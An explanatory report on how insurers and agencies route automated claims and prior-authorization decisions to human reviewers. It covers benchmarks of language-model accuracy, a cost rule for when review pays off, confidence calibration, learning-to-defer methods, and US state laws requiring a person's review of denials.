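# Human review of automated claims decisions: reviewers' duties, skills and feedback to the system

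## How claims are decided and where machines come in

Claims adjudication means deciding whether an insurer or a public agency owes someone money, and how much. The claim may concern a dented car, a hospital bill, a lost job or an injury from military service. It may also come before the expense, since health insurers often want to approve a treatment in advance, a step they call prior authorization. Clerks, adjusters, nurses and physicians once did nearly all this work by hand. Software now does much of it, and for some claims it handles everything from receipt to payment or refusal, which the industry calls straight-through processing. For others it prepares the file or proposes an answer, and a reviewer (an adjuster, a nurse, a physician, a benefits officer) checks the result. Lawmakers and insurers both point to that reviewer as the protection against wrong decisions. How well the reviewer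 protects against them depends partly on which stage of the claim the software handled.

### A home claim from first report to appeal

Suppose a homeowner comes back from a weekend away to find water across her kitchen floor, the lower cabinets swollen and the floorboards lifting. She shuts off the water, photographs the damage and reports it through her insurer's app. This first report gives the insurer a date, an address and a rough account of what happened.

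She then gathers much of the evidence herself. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's guide for policyholders, *Consider the value of a claim*, advises people to have receipts and photographs ready and to keep copies of everything. Insurers in Washington do not have to send an adjuster to the house, and they have 30 days from the filing date to inspect the damage. In this case, an adjuster comes. The homeowner also has the plumber's invoice, which records a split supply line under the sink and some dark, soft wood at the back of the cabinet.

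The insurer checks eligibility in seconds by looking up whether the policy was in force on the date of the loss and whether it applies to the address. Determining the cause of the loss takes longer. Openly's *How does the home insurance claim process work* explains that home insurance generally covers sudden, accidental damage but not gradual deterioration, wear and tear or maintenance problems. For example, a water line that splits counts as sudden damage, but soft, dark wood suggests a leak that had gone on for months.

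Coverage is a separate question from cause because it depends on the wording of the contract, though the two blur in practice. According to The Zebra's *What Happens After You File a Homeowners Insurance Claim?*, the adjuster compares the cause with the policy's covered and excluded events, then checks the limits, the deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears) and any endorsements (clauses that change the standard policy). A homeowners policy usually covers water damage from a burst pipe, but flood damage usually requires a separate flood policy.

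The contractor's estimate comes to $19,000. Of that, $2,600 is for the old rot, which the policy excludes, and $2,200 is for a stone worktop better than the one she had. That leaves $14,200, and after a $1,000 deductible the insurer pays $13,200. If the adjuster had looked at the same photographs and blamed the whole loss on a slow leak, the insurer would have refused the whole claim.

She can contest either outcome. Washington policyholders have a right to an appraisal when they disagree about the amount of a loss, and they can hire a licensed public adjuster to appraise the loss and negotiate for them. A dispute over cause or coverage usually goes back to the insurer first, then perhaps to the state regulator or a court.

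Insurers can use software at almost any of these points. Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, summarised answers from 194 home insurers for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state insurance regulators work together. Forty-four insurers used machine-learning models to triage claims, or sort them for handling. Forty-four also used them for subrogation, the insurer's attempt to recover its payment from whoever caused the loss (in the kitchen, perhaps the maker of the supply line), and 36 used them to evaluate images of damage. Only two used a model to set the settlement amount. The regulators asked only about more advanced models, so these counts would not include a simple rule that paid small claims automatically.

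### Health and disability claims

In health insurance, the hard question is whether the care is medically necessary, and the cause of the illness or injury seldom matters. A reviewer decides by comparing the patient's record with clinical criteria, which insurers call utilization review. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) divides it by timing into prior authorization (before the care), concurrent review (during it) and retrospective review (afterwards). A refusal afterwards leaves somebody with a bill, whereas a refusal in advance may mean that the treatment never happens.

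Patients often take no part in the paperwork, because the hospital or clinic submits the request. Providers now use AI to write up visits, choose billing codes and prepare submissions, and some patients use it to draft appeals, so the reviewer may be reading machine-written text from both. A patient with private coverage who loses an appeal inside the plan can take it to external review, where an organisation independent of the plan decides.

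A disability benefit claim differs more sharply from the kitchen claim. In the United States, a claim for veterans' compensation generally depends on three findings: the veteran has a current disability, something happened during service, and medical evidence connects the two. A benefits officer then rates the disability from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The rating sets a monthly payment that may last for life, so a mistake affects every payment until someone corrects it. The amount depends on a judgement about severity rather than a contractor's estimate. The evidence is often decades old, and the Department of Veterans Affairs must help the veteran collect it. A veteran who disagrees can submit new evidence, ask a more senior reviewer to look again, or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

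### Rules, predictive models and language models

The oldest kind of software in claims work applies fixed rules written by a programmer. For example, a claim is refused if the policy lapsed before the date of loss, and nothing is paid if the estimate is below the deductible. The same file always gives the same result, and anyone with access can read why. KFF notes that decision trees of this sort have generated treatment approvals for some time. Fixed rules fail when the data are wrong, as when a premium payment is recorded late and an active policy appears to have lapsed, or when a case comes up that the programmer did not foresee.

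A predictive model derives its own pattern from past claims and uses it to produce a number. For the kitchen, it might give an 82% probability that the claim needs an inspection, or a 4% probability of fraud. The number has no effect until someone decides what should happen above or below a given value. Because the pattern comes from the insurer's own history, it can include old mistakes. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that such tools can entrench past errors by treating historical denials as true signals of what was appropriate.

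Language models generate text. Given the plumber's invoice, the photographs and the policy, one could summarise the file, list the relevant clauses and draft the letter to the homeowner. Mello and colleagues found that tools for health insurers often determine whether a patient meets the requirements for prior authorization and produce the resulting recommendations and correspondence. The typical error of a language model is a fluent summary that leaves out a fact, such as the soft wood behind the cabinet, or adds a detail that no document contains.

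The reviewer's task depends on the form of the system's output. A score or summary leaves the judgement to the reviewer, while a recommendation ("pay $13,200, exclude the rot") proposes an outcome that the reviewer can still change. A decision is a recommendation that goes to the payment system without a person checking it first. An insurer can switch between the two by changing a setting, without changing the model.

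### Where the person stands

The adjuster in the kitchen case could occupy any of four positions. In one, she decides with the machine's help, reading the file and the software's summary before reaching her own answer. In another, she approves each output, so the software proposes $13,200 and nothing happens until she accepts or changes it. These two look much alike from the outside because a person signs every claim, but in the second the software produces an answer before she does.

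The reviewer could instead handle only exceptions. The software settles most claims itself and flags the rest for her, for reasons such as a large sum, suspected fraud or the model's low confidence in its answer. A claim that the software gets wrong with high confidence never reaches her unless it is flagged for another reason.

A reviewer could also check a sample of decisions after claimants have been paid or refused. Suppose the software settles 10,000 claims a month and gets one in a hundred wrong. A reviewer who re-decides 200 of them, picked at random, will on average come across two of the 100 mistakes. Over several months, this gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but it does little for the other 98 claimants whose claims were wrongly decided each month.

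The NAIC's survey of 93 health insurers, *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, uses a coarser scale. "Support" means that a model supplies information without suggesting an action, "augmentation" that it suggests an answer to a person who decides, and "automation" that it runs without human intervention. Of the 84 insurers that answered, 54 said none of their algorithms were in the automation class, and 21 said 5% were. These answers don't show how many claims are decided without a person, because they give shares of algorithms, and a single algorithm may handle a very large number of claims. The survey also left out fixed rules, so an insurer could truthfully answer zero and still refuse thousands of claims with no person involved.

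### Two kinds of wrong decision

An insurer can wrongly refuse money it owes or pay money it does not owe. The harm from a denial falls quickly on one person. Carroll (2025), in a presentation on health plans' use of AI, cited a KFF survey of patients whose insurers had denied claims: 26% had significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care, 24% saw their health decline and 55% paid more than they had expected. The survey covered both correct and mistaken denials, so these figures show how a denial can affect a patient, not how often insurers make mistakes.

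Many people share the cost of a wrongful payment. The insurer bears it first, then other policyholders through their premiums, while in a public programme taxpayers bear it. Public benefits are a partial exception, because an agency that finds an overpayment may demand the money back from someone who has already spent it on rent.

The two errors are also found in different ways. Insurers have the records and the motive to look for wrongful payments, and 42% of the home insurers in Gaffney's survey used AI in fraud detection, mostly to refer claims for investigation. Wrongful denials are found mainly when claimants object, and few do. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older people, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, according to KFF figures cited by Carroll.

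Out of 1,000 denials, about 117 were appealed and about 96 of those were reversed. The share of all denials that were wrong would be roughly one in ten if the other 883 were all correct, and eight in ten if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true share is probably well inside that range, since people tend to appeal the denials that look worst, and some reversals follow from a document that the doctor forgot to send the first time. The appeals data alone cannot narrow the range much.

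A few insurers told the NAIC that they were exploring models to flag claims at risk of overpayment or underpayment for a person to examine. An insurer that counts only the errors that happen to surface will notice more of its overpayments than of its wrongful denials, and software tuned on those counts will have the same bias.

### How many insurers use these tools

Of the 93 health insurers in the NAIC survey, conducted between October 2024 and January 2025, 84% said they used AI or machine learning somewhere in their operations. Mello and colleagues report from the same survey that 37% used AI for prior authorization, 44% for claims adjudication and 56% for utilization management, the broader set of activities around utilization review. These three percentages match the NAIC's counts only if one includes insurers that planned to start using AI for those purposes within a year.

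| Health insurers (of 93) | Already in production | Planned within a year | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 (19%) | 16 | 34 (37%) |
| Claims adjudication | 31 (33%) | 10 | 41 (44%) |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 (45%) | 10 | 52 (56%) |

*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives different percentages, 62% in production for adjudication and 29% for prior authorization, because it excludes insurers with no plans for AI in that area. The survey answers are also not quite consistent. In the questions about individual policies, 29 insurers reported a model in production that reviewed prior authorization requests for approval, more than the 18 in the table. Only four reported one that reviewed requests for denial. One insurer said its model never denied requests, but either approved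 them or sent them to a person.

Motor insurers took up AI in claims earlier than other insurers and have gone further with it. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, compared the NAIC's surveys and found that 80% of motor insurers were using, planning or exploring AI in claims in 2021, against 60% of home insurers in 2023 and 54% of health insurers for adjudication in 2025. The gap is widest in setting settlement amounts, which Gaffney found 50 motor insurers used models to determine, against two home insurers. This is probably because a bumper has a part number and a standard repair time, unlike a rotten kitchen cabinet.

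More recent surveys put adoption higher, though they define it loosely. AM Best, a credit rating agency, reported in April 2026 that 41% of more than 150 insurers and managing agents were actively using AI across core business areas. By October, Moody's had found AI in production across core operations at two-thirds of insurers and brokers (Recamara, 2026, *AI now mainstream at North American insurers*). The samples differ, so these two figures do not establish a trend. In property insurance, Sedgwick (2026), which sells claims services, put the share of insurers using AI tools at 58 to 82%, with only 12% claiming fully mature capabilities.

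Just 13% of US motor and home customers said they had used AI to process a claim, according to CollisionWeek's *J.D. Power Finds Nearly One-Third of Insurance Customers Use AI* (2026), but customers would hardly notice a model that sorted their claims behind the scenes. Health insurers still want people to review some decisions. Insurance Business' *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* describes a survey in which 72% of health insurers and other payers said that clinical recommendations should always get human review, however capable the AI, and 60% said the same of appeals.

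## Choosing which claims, and which steps, a person reviews

Most insurers receive more claims than their reviewers could read closely, so they have to choose which ones a person reviews. That choice should start from the mistakes the software makes, since a reviewer can add little where the software is already right.

### Where language models go wrong on a claim

*InsClaimBench* (2026), a test built by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, contains 3,780 synthetic claim files for motor, property and health insurance. Claims experts and language models first broke policy terms and insurance law into yes-or-no questions, about 23 for each file. A language model then wrote files in which every question had a set answer. The answers inform three larger judgements: whether the contract and the claimant are eligible, what happened and why, and whether the policy covers it. These judgements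 determine whether the insurer pays, and a formula gives the amount.

In one worked example, a patient needs treatment during the policy's waiting period, when the insurer would not normally pay, but an exception for accidents means it owes the claim. The bill is 24,000 yuan, of which 2,000 falls outside the policy and other compensation has covered 10,000. The policy reimburses half of the first 10,000 of the remaining 12,000 yuan and all of the rest, so the insurer owes 7,000. A model could answer every other question correctly but miss the accident exception and conclude that the insurer owes nothing.

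The six models in the test decided correctly whether to pay in 74 to 80% of the files. Four claims experts worked through about a tenth of the material without seeing the answers and got 96.8% right. The models did worse when they also had to get the amount right, with the best at 73% and the weakest at 48%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate model on single questions, at 95.5%, but it answered every question in a file correctly only 36.9% of the time, and no other model did better. This is close to what independent mistakes would produce, since a model with a 95.5% chance of getting each question right would get 23 in a row right about 35% of the time. The experts got every question right in 92.5% of their files, although their accuracy on single questions was slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, at 94.0%. The experts' two figures can both be right only if their mistakes were concentrated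 in a small share of the files, which is unusual, so the 92.5% deserves some caution.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a leading model in mid-2026, and several of the other five were smaller or cheaper. Stronger models have come out since and would probably score higher. But real files are messier than these, with missing pages and documents that contradict each other. The models also read only text, so they didn't have to judge evidence such as a photograph of a wet floor. *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of nine models on actuarial work, also suggests that real files would be harder for models. Its models did well on standard calculations but fell behind human experts on long case files.

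### Checking steps as well as outcomes

All six models in InsClaimBench were least accurate at judging what happened and why, at 70 to 76%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73% on that judgement and about 92% on each of the other two. Based on the study's counts, about 425 of its roughly 750 wrong payout decisions included an error about the cause. Errors about eligibility were much rarer, but the payout decision was wrong in 63% of the files that had one, compared with 42% of the files with an error about the cause.

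An insurer could therefore give an adjuster one step of a claim and leave the others to software. In the kitchen claim, she would look at the split supply line and the dark wood, decide how much of the damage was sudden, and hand the file back to the software. She might also decide whether an expense falls under an exclusion, as the old rot did. GPT-5.6 Sol got this wrong in 44% of the property files where the question applied.

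Ordinary fixed-rule software should probably do the arithmetic. In one study, researchers altered selected facts in a file and looked at what each model changed in response. Even when a model had the original amount right and answered all the affected questions correctly, it got the new amount wrong in 9 to 19% of cases.

The same experiment bears on claims that change partway through. When a new fact reversed the right answer to a larger judgement that a model had made correctly on the original file, the model got 29 to 40% of the revised judgements wrong. Real claims often change like this. A plumber's invoice may arrive a week after the photographs and conflict with them, which is a good reason to send the file to a person even if the software was confident the first time.

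A correct decision to pay or refuse a claim is weak evidence that the steps behind it were correct. In 48 to 67% of all files, depending on the model, the decision was right but at least one of the smaller answers was wrong. This is partly due to the design of the test, in which the models answered the smaller questions and made the payout decision in separate requests. The wrong answers didn't feed into the decision, so the result shows that the models were inconsistent, not that they reached the right decision through faulty reasoning.

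Still, the wrong answers would matter to an insurer that keeps them on file. A model might arrive at $13,200 for the kitchen but record the wrong cause of the leak, which could spoil the insurer's attempt to recover the money from the maker of the supply line. A reviewer who looks only at the total would approve the claim, and a quality review that compared only totals would not catch the error.

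### Rules that send a claim to a person

The simplest routing rule is a limit on the claim amount. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system for Australian households whose food spoils in a power cut. For claims up to 500 Australian dollars, seven AI agents check the cover, the weather on the day and signs of fraud, then work out a payment for a person to confirm. A limit caps what the insurer can lose on one claim, but claimants can learn the limit and stay under it, and a sum that is trivial to the insurer may cover a household's groceries for a week.

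Claims also go to a person when a fraud flag marks something in the file that looks wrong. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that a system at the reinsurer Swiss Re raised more than 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the alerts turned out to be fraud, since each false alert takes an investigator's time and delays an honest claimant.

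With a confidence threshold, the software handles a claim alone when its confidence score is high enough and sends the rest to a person. Allianz uses something similar for pet insurance in Germany, where software reads the vet's invoice, compares it with the policy and sends uncertain cases to a person. In 2025, 49.7% of these claims went through with no person involved, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

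Another rule requires a person to review every proposed refusal. It applies in WISeR, a pilot in traditional Medicare that since January 2026 has required advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states. Private technology companies handle the requests, and Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that a clinician must review every denial. The companies' pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim, so the firm responsible for the review gains from a refusal, though it loses that payment if the patient wins on appeal. Despite the review requirement, the federal agency in charge confronted four of the six firms in the pilot's first months over problems that included backlogs and questionable patterns of denials.

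Insurers can also decide which requests to review based on who submits them. Under a "gold card", a doctor whose requests are nearly always approved is exempt from prior authorization. A 2021 Texas law grants physicians this exemption for a service once an insurer has approved at least 90% of their requests for it. Pierce (2025) reported for the state's medical association, in *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up*, that fewer than 4% of physicians had qualified four years later. An analysis prepared for the Texas Legislature relayed a complaint that the six-month evaluation period was too short, and the state extended it to a year.

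WISeR added gold-card exemptions in the summer of 2026. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) gives the requirement as 90% approval on at least ten requests. *CMS WISeR Model Introduces Gold Carding Exemptions in Texas* (2026), from the podiatrists' association APMA, also gives 90% and adds that the exemption lasts a year. However, Virtix Health, which runs the reviews in Washington state, set the threshold at 80% in its *July WISeR Updates* (2026).

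Ten requests is a small sample for judging a provider. If each request is independent, a provider whose requests merit approval 80% of the time will still have nine or more out of ten approved about 38% of the time. A provider whose requests merit approval 90% of the time will get fewer than nine approved about 26% of the time. At the 62% initial approval rate that the National Law Review reports from early Texas data, about one provider in 17 would pass by luck. Once a provider is exempt, the insurer can't see a change in their habits unless it keeps checking some of their requests.

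All these rules leave some claims that no person looks at, such as small, unflagged claims that the software pays with high confidence. In a random audit, a person re-decides claims picked by chance, whatever their score, so some of these claims get checked too. The audit can find mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for.

### Software that may pay but never refuse

Approve-only automation combines several of these rules. Software may pay a claim or approve a treatment by itself but must send every possible refusal to a person. Allianz has given two different accounts of its Australian system. In one, a person makes every payment decision. Only the other, in which potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, describes approve-only automation.

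The case for reviewing only proposed refusals is that, when most claims are owed, refusals are more likely to be wrong than payments. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive in a month, the insurer owes 9,000 of them, and the software classifies 95% of the owed claims and 95% of the others correctly. It proposes to pay 8,550 claims that are owed and 50 that are not, and to refuse 950 that are not owed and 450 that are. Only 0.6% of the proposed payments are wrong, but 32% of the proposed refusals are, because owed claims are so common that even a small error rate among them produces many wrong refusals. Reviewers who see only the 1,400 proposed refusals therefore have a good chance of finding errors to correct.

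The weakness is that nobody reviews the 50 wrongful payments, and hardly anyone complains to an insurer about being paid too much. Claimants and repairers may also learn what the software accepts. If it then detected only half of the claims that are not owed, it would pay 500 of them, and 5.5% of its payments would be wrong.

Underwriting, the decision whether to offer a policy, provides a parallel. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) compared an AI agent's decisions on 500 commercial applications with those of experts. The agent would have wrongly accepted 3.6% of the applications and wrongly refused 2%, so a person who checked only the refusals would have missed the larger group of errors. Adding a second model to criticise the first one's draft cut both rates to 1% and raised the median processing time from 15 to 20 minutes.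 In a claims system, a similar critic could check proposed payments that no person reviews. It wouldn't replace an audit, because both models may miss the same errors.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a claim is worth a person's review depends on five quantities. Let p be the chance that the automatic decision is wrong and L the loss if it is. Let r be the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, q the share of right decisions that they change to wrong ones, and c the cost of a review.

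If nobody reviews the claim, the expected loss is p·L. If somebody does, the insurer pays c, still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost (1 − r)·p·L on average, and also suffers the new errors that the reviewer introduces, which cost q·(1 − p)·L. A review is worthwhile when the second total is lower than the first, and after cancelling terms that gives:

r·p·L − q·(1 − p)·L > c

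The first term is the money saved by catching errors and the second is the money lost by spoiling good decisions. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (c/L + q) / (r + q)

If a wrong decision causes a $2,000 loss, a review costs $40, and reviewers catch 60% of errors (r) but spoil 1% of right decisions (q), the threshold is 0.03 / 0.61. The insurer should therefore send a claim to a person when the software's chance of being wrong is above about 4.9%. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to 0.03 / 0.21, or about 14.3%. Worse reviewers should see fewer claims because they correct fewer errors for the same $40. The actual values of r and q have to be measured, and both depend on how the software presents its answer.

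| Loss from an error | Review if p exceeds (reviewers catch 60%) | Review if p exceeds (reviewers catch 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 27.9% | 81.0% |
| $2,000 | 4.9% | 14.3% |
| $20,000 | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The table holds the review cost at $40 and the spoiling rate at 1%. It shows why an amount limit is a reasonable rough rule, since on a $250 claim the software would have to be quite unreliable before a review paid for itself. For very large claims, the review cost stops mattering and the threshold settles near q / (r + q), which is 1.6% for the better reviewers. Below that level, a reviewer does more harm than good, whatever the claim's size.

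*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler version, in which the person is always right. The software should then act alone only when its chance of being correct is above 1 − c/L, which is 98% for a $2,000 claim. The threshold is 95.1% when r = 0.6 and q = 0.01, so an insurer that assumed such reviewers were perfect would send them many claims on which review loses money.

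A single L is also too simple, because the two kinds of error differ in cost. Datos Insights' *AI Oversight Isn't a Yes-or-No Question* lists the imbalance between errors, and how easily someone can undo the decision, among the factors that should determine how much oversight a system gets. It gives a coverage denial as an example of a decision that is hard to undo. Suppose a wrongful refusal does $20,000 of harm, including what the patient suffers, and a wrongful payment costs $2,000. A reviewer of a proposed refusal might catch the $20,000 error and might introduce the $2,000 one, so the threshold falls to about 0.5%. For a proposed payment the errors are reversed, and the threshold rises to about 17%.

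These numbers lead to something close to approve-only automation, though nobody set that as a principle. They also depend on whose losses the insurer counts. If it counts only its own money, a denial that nobody appeals costs it nothing, and the formula will leave denials unreviewed. This is partly why a legal duty to review every denial makes sense.

### Whether a confidence score means what it appears to

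In practice, the p in the cost rule comes from the software's confidence score. A claim that scores 96% has a 4% chance of being wrong only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 96% of all claims with that score turn out to be right.

One can test this easily with a set of claims whose right answers are known, by sorting them into bands by score and comparing the average score in each band with the share decided correctly. Suppose 600 claims score 96% and 540 of them (90%) are right, while 400 score 70% and 300 of them (75%) are right. The gaps are 6 and 5 points, and weighting them by the number of claims gives 5.6 points, which statisticians call the expected calibration error. The software is overconfident on the higher-scoring claims, where that does most harm. Under the cost rule for $2,000 claims, all 600 would go through without review, since a 4% risk is below 4.9%. But the true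 risk is 10%, and reviewing them would have saved about $62 each.

The test requires correct answers for claims at every score, including those the software settled alone. An insurer that sends only uncertain claims to people will lack answers for the rest, which is another reason to run random audits.

Even well-calibrated confidence scores can be useless for choosing which claims a person reviews. Suppose the software is right 81% of the time and gives every claim a score of 81%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but no threshold separates the correct decisions from the incorrect ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a similar problem in a small open model. They had it answer 10,705 questions, mostly about short passages of text, and compared eight ways of scoring its confidence. When the model stated its own confidence,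 the scores had a calibration error of only 0.07, but they took only eight distinct values, and no threshold on them could pick out a set of answers that was 90% correct.

The best of the eight was a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. It ranked the answers well, though its raw scores had a calibration error of 0.22. With its threshold set so that 95% of accepted answers were right, it could accept 62% of all answers. The rest went to a queue, where 43% were wrong. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from the raw scores to the observed share of right answers, cut the calibration error to 0.006. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't fix a score that ranks them badly.

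The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between a system's confidence score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. One part of it grows with calibration error, and another lowers it when confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. An insurer choosing between vendors should ask for these two parts separately, and for the share of claims each system could settle without human review at a fixed accuracy.

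The share that can be automated may be small. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested seven models on marking students' short answers. If no more than 5% of the automatic marks were to be wrong, the best runs could mark only about 11 to 20% of the answers automatically. The models' stated confidence was the best calibrated signal in that study, which supports using it to decide which answers to automate. In Alves and Vermeersch's comparison, stated confidence was also well calibrated but barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so an insurer should not assume that a method that worked on another task will work on its claims.

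A model's average calibration can also hide large errors on particular types of decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation, and found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80%, close to the true figure of 78%. In individual conditions, however, its estimate ranged from 38 points too low (on loans) to 27 points too high (on toxic comments). A claims system might likewise be underconfident on car bumper claims and overconfident on medical claims, and an insurer would find this only by testing each type of claim separately.

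### Too few reviewers, and models that learn to hand over

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer is always free. After a hailstorm, all reviewers are busy, and sending one more claim to the queue delays all the others. In the model of congested reviewers in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the cost of handing over a case depends on the state of the queue. An insurer can allow for this by raising c until the number of claims above the threshold matches what its reviewers can handle. If c rises from $40 to $160, the threshold for a $2,000 claim rises from 4.9% to 14.8%.

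When reviewers can't check every claim, ranking claims by uncertainty alone can put them in the wrong order. For example, with r = 0.6, q = 0.01 and a review cost of $40, reviewing a $20,000 claim with a 3% chance of error is worth $126 on average, while reviewing a $1,000 claim with a 20% chance of error is worth $72.

Reviewers' accuracy also varies from person to person and from hour to hour. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy vary with the work they have already done that day, and sets lower and upper limits on how much work they receive. This means r in the cost rule is not constant, and the threshold may need to be higher for the hundredth claim of a shift than for the tenth.

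A threshold depends only on the software's chance of being right, while a family of methods called learning to defer also takes the reviewer's chance into account. Developers take past cases for which they have the software's answer, the reviewer's answer and the right one, and train a model to predict which of the two will do better on a new case. Suppose the software has a 70% chance of being right about an unusual policy clause and a typical reviewer has a 60% chance. A threshold set above 70% would send that claim to the reviewer, but a model trained to defer would leave it with the software. The model would send the reviewer a claim on which the software has a 90% chance and the reviewer 99%, if the loss from an error were large enough.

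The methods need a lot of data, and many make assumptions that would not hold in a claims department. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most work on learning to defer involves one model, one human and a rule fixed in advance from old data, and that few studies estimate how good each agent is while also respecting limits on its workload. In insurance, the right answer is also hard to establish, because a reviewer's decision is not always correct. A model trained as if it were would overrate the reviewers.

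Most of these methods hand over whole cases. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule, called optimal dispatching, for handing over parts of a case. The software first assesses every factor in a file, and the rule then chooses the few on which to ask a person. In its simplest form, the value of asking about a factor is the variation in people's answers that the software's answer fails to predict, multiplied by the square of how strongly the final outcome depends on that unpredicted part.

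The size of the disagreement between software and people does not directly determine which steps a person should review. If the software always prices a kitchen repair 10% too low, the insurer can correct the price by arithmetic without asking anyone. If the software calls nearly every leak sudden, when adjusters find that some are and some aren't, its answer carries almost no information about the cause. The whole claim depends on the cause, so the insurer should ask the adjuster about it.

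Tan and colleagues tested the rule on peer review, using up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and ten aspects of each, such as novelty and clarity. With human views on only three aspects, chosen by the rule, they could predict a paper's average score almost as well as with all ten, to within 0.013 points on a ten-point scale. Rules that picked the most important aspects, or those where the AI and the reviewers disagreed most, did substantially worse. A language model derived the human views from the published reviews, so the figures are probably optimistic. The rule also chose the same three aspects for every paper. A similar result for claims would let an insurer train its staff on only a few steps, but nobody has yet shown one.

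A fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, suggests how the division of work may change as models improve. Using GPT-4o in mid-2024, they estimated how often people classify a statement correctly when they see an AI's assessment of it, calculated the best design from those estimates, and tested the prediction. The best design automated the statements on which the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. When they recalculated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best design still gave people some statements, but far fewer, and did only negligibly better than full automation. Their participants were ordinary people checking facts, whereas an adjuster can telephone the plumber or inspect the wood, so I expect claims reviewers to stay useful for longer on cases where they can get new information.

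### When the scores are wrong or the claims change

A threshold works only while incoming claims resemble those it was tested on. Alves and Vermeersch applied their best scorer to six sets of questions that were not in its training data. The underlying model was right 65% of the time on these questions, down from 81%. With the threshold kept at 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. When the researchers reset the threshold to restore 95% accuracy, the software could accept only 21% of the answers. For an insurer, the equivalent would be a review queue that grows from 38% of claims to 79%.

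Claims change with events such as a new policy wording, a hailstorm or a new kind of fake invoice. A change in the mix of claims can make a model's probability estimates less reliable even if each type of claim stays the same. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, had language models estimate from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The court had found one in 90% of the training cases, and a formula for combining the evidence used that share as its starting point. On a test sample in which only half the cases were violations, the formula raised the calibration error from about 0.16 to 0.46. The same could happen if an insurer trained a model on all its claims, most of them payable, and then used it on claims picked out by the fraud team.

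Saka also set thresholds by a method called risk control, which uses past cases to keep the error rate among automatic decisions below a chosen limit. The limit holds only if new cases are like the past ones. Across 1,000 cases, the tuned system was 96.8% accurate on those it decided automatically, and it sent 96.3% of its would-be errors to a person. An untuned version was 85.9% accurate and sent 72.1% of its would-be errors to a person. Judging by the published figures, however, the tuned system decided only about a sixth of the cases automatically. Reviewers may also miss errors sent to them. If they caught 60%, about 5% of all cases would still be wrong after review, roughly ten times as many as the system got wrong in its automatic decisions.

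Replacing the model can also change which claims go to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how accurate each model had to be before it acted alone more often than it asked for help. The threshold was 56% for a small Qwen model and 81% for a larger one, and 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. An insurer that lets the model decide when to ask for help would get a new routing rule with each upgrade, one that nobody chose. Training helped a great deal. One model learned to apply the cost rule almost perfectly when the prompt included its accuracy, but fell to about 84% when the prompt left that figure out. It seems safer to keep the threshold in ordinary code and to test calibration again before each new version goes live.

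Allianz has dashboards that compare its software's outputs with actual claim outcomes, which should reveal some of these problems. But outcomes can take months to arrive, and a wrongful payment may never show up in them. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review a fraction of the high-confidence answers, both to detect a change and to supply data for retraining. An insurer that has just rewritten its hail cover could send every hail claim to an adjuster until enough of those reviews have come in, and leave the threshold for burst pipes unchanged.

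## What the law requires of the human reviewer

A growing number of US states require a person to take part when a health insurer wants to refuse care as medically unnecessary, however confident the software is. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists the newest of these laws. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) found that the laws it compared all let AI assist but bar insurers from relying on it as the sole basis for denying care. That principle leaves open how closely the person must review the claim, which could range from reading the whole medical record to clicking a button to approve the denial.

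### A person must take part

The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) lets software do the initial review of a prior authorization request, but software may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on grounds of medical necessity. Downgrading includes moving an urgent request into the ordinary queue, which an insurer might think of as mere sorting.

"Sole basis" is a weak test because any second reason, however thin, arguably satisfies it. An earlier text of the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444* used the same phrase, but legislators replaced it. The version they passed, *Senate Bill 444* (2026), bars software from issuing a refusal to a patient until a person or a review company has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates", meaning roughly a clinician from a field like the requesting doctor's.

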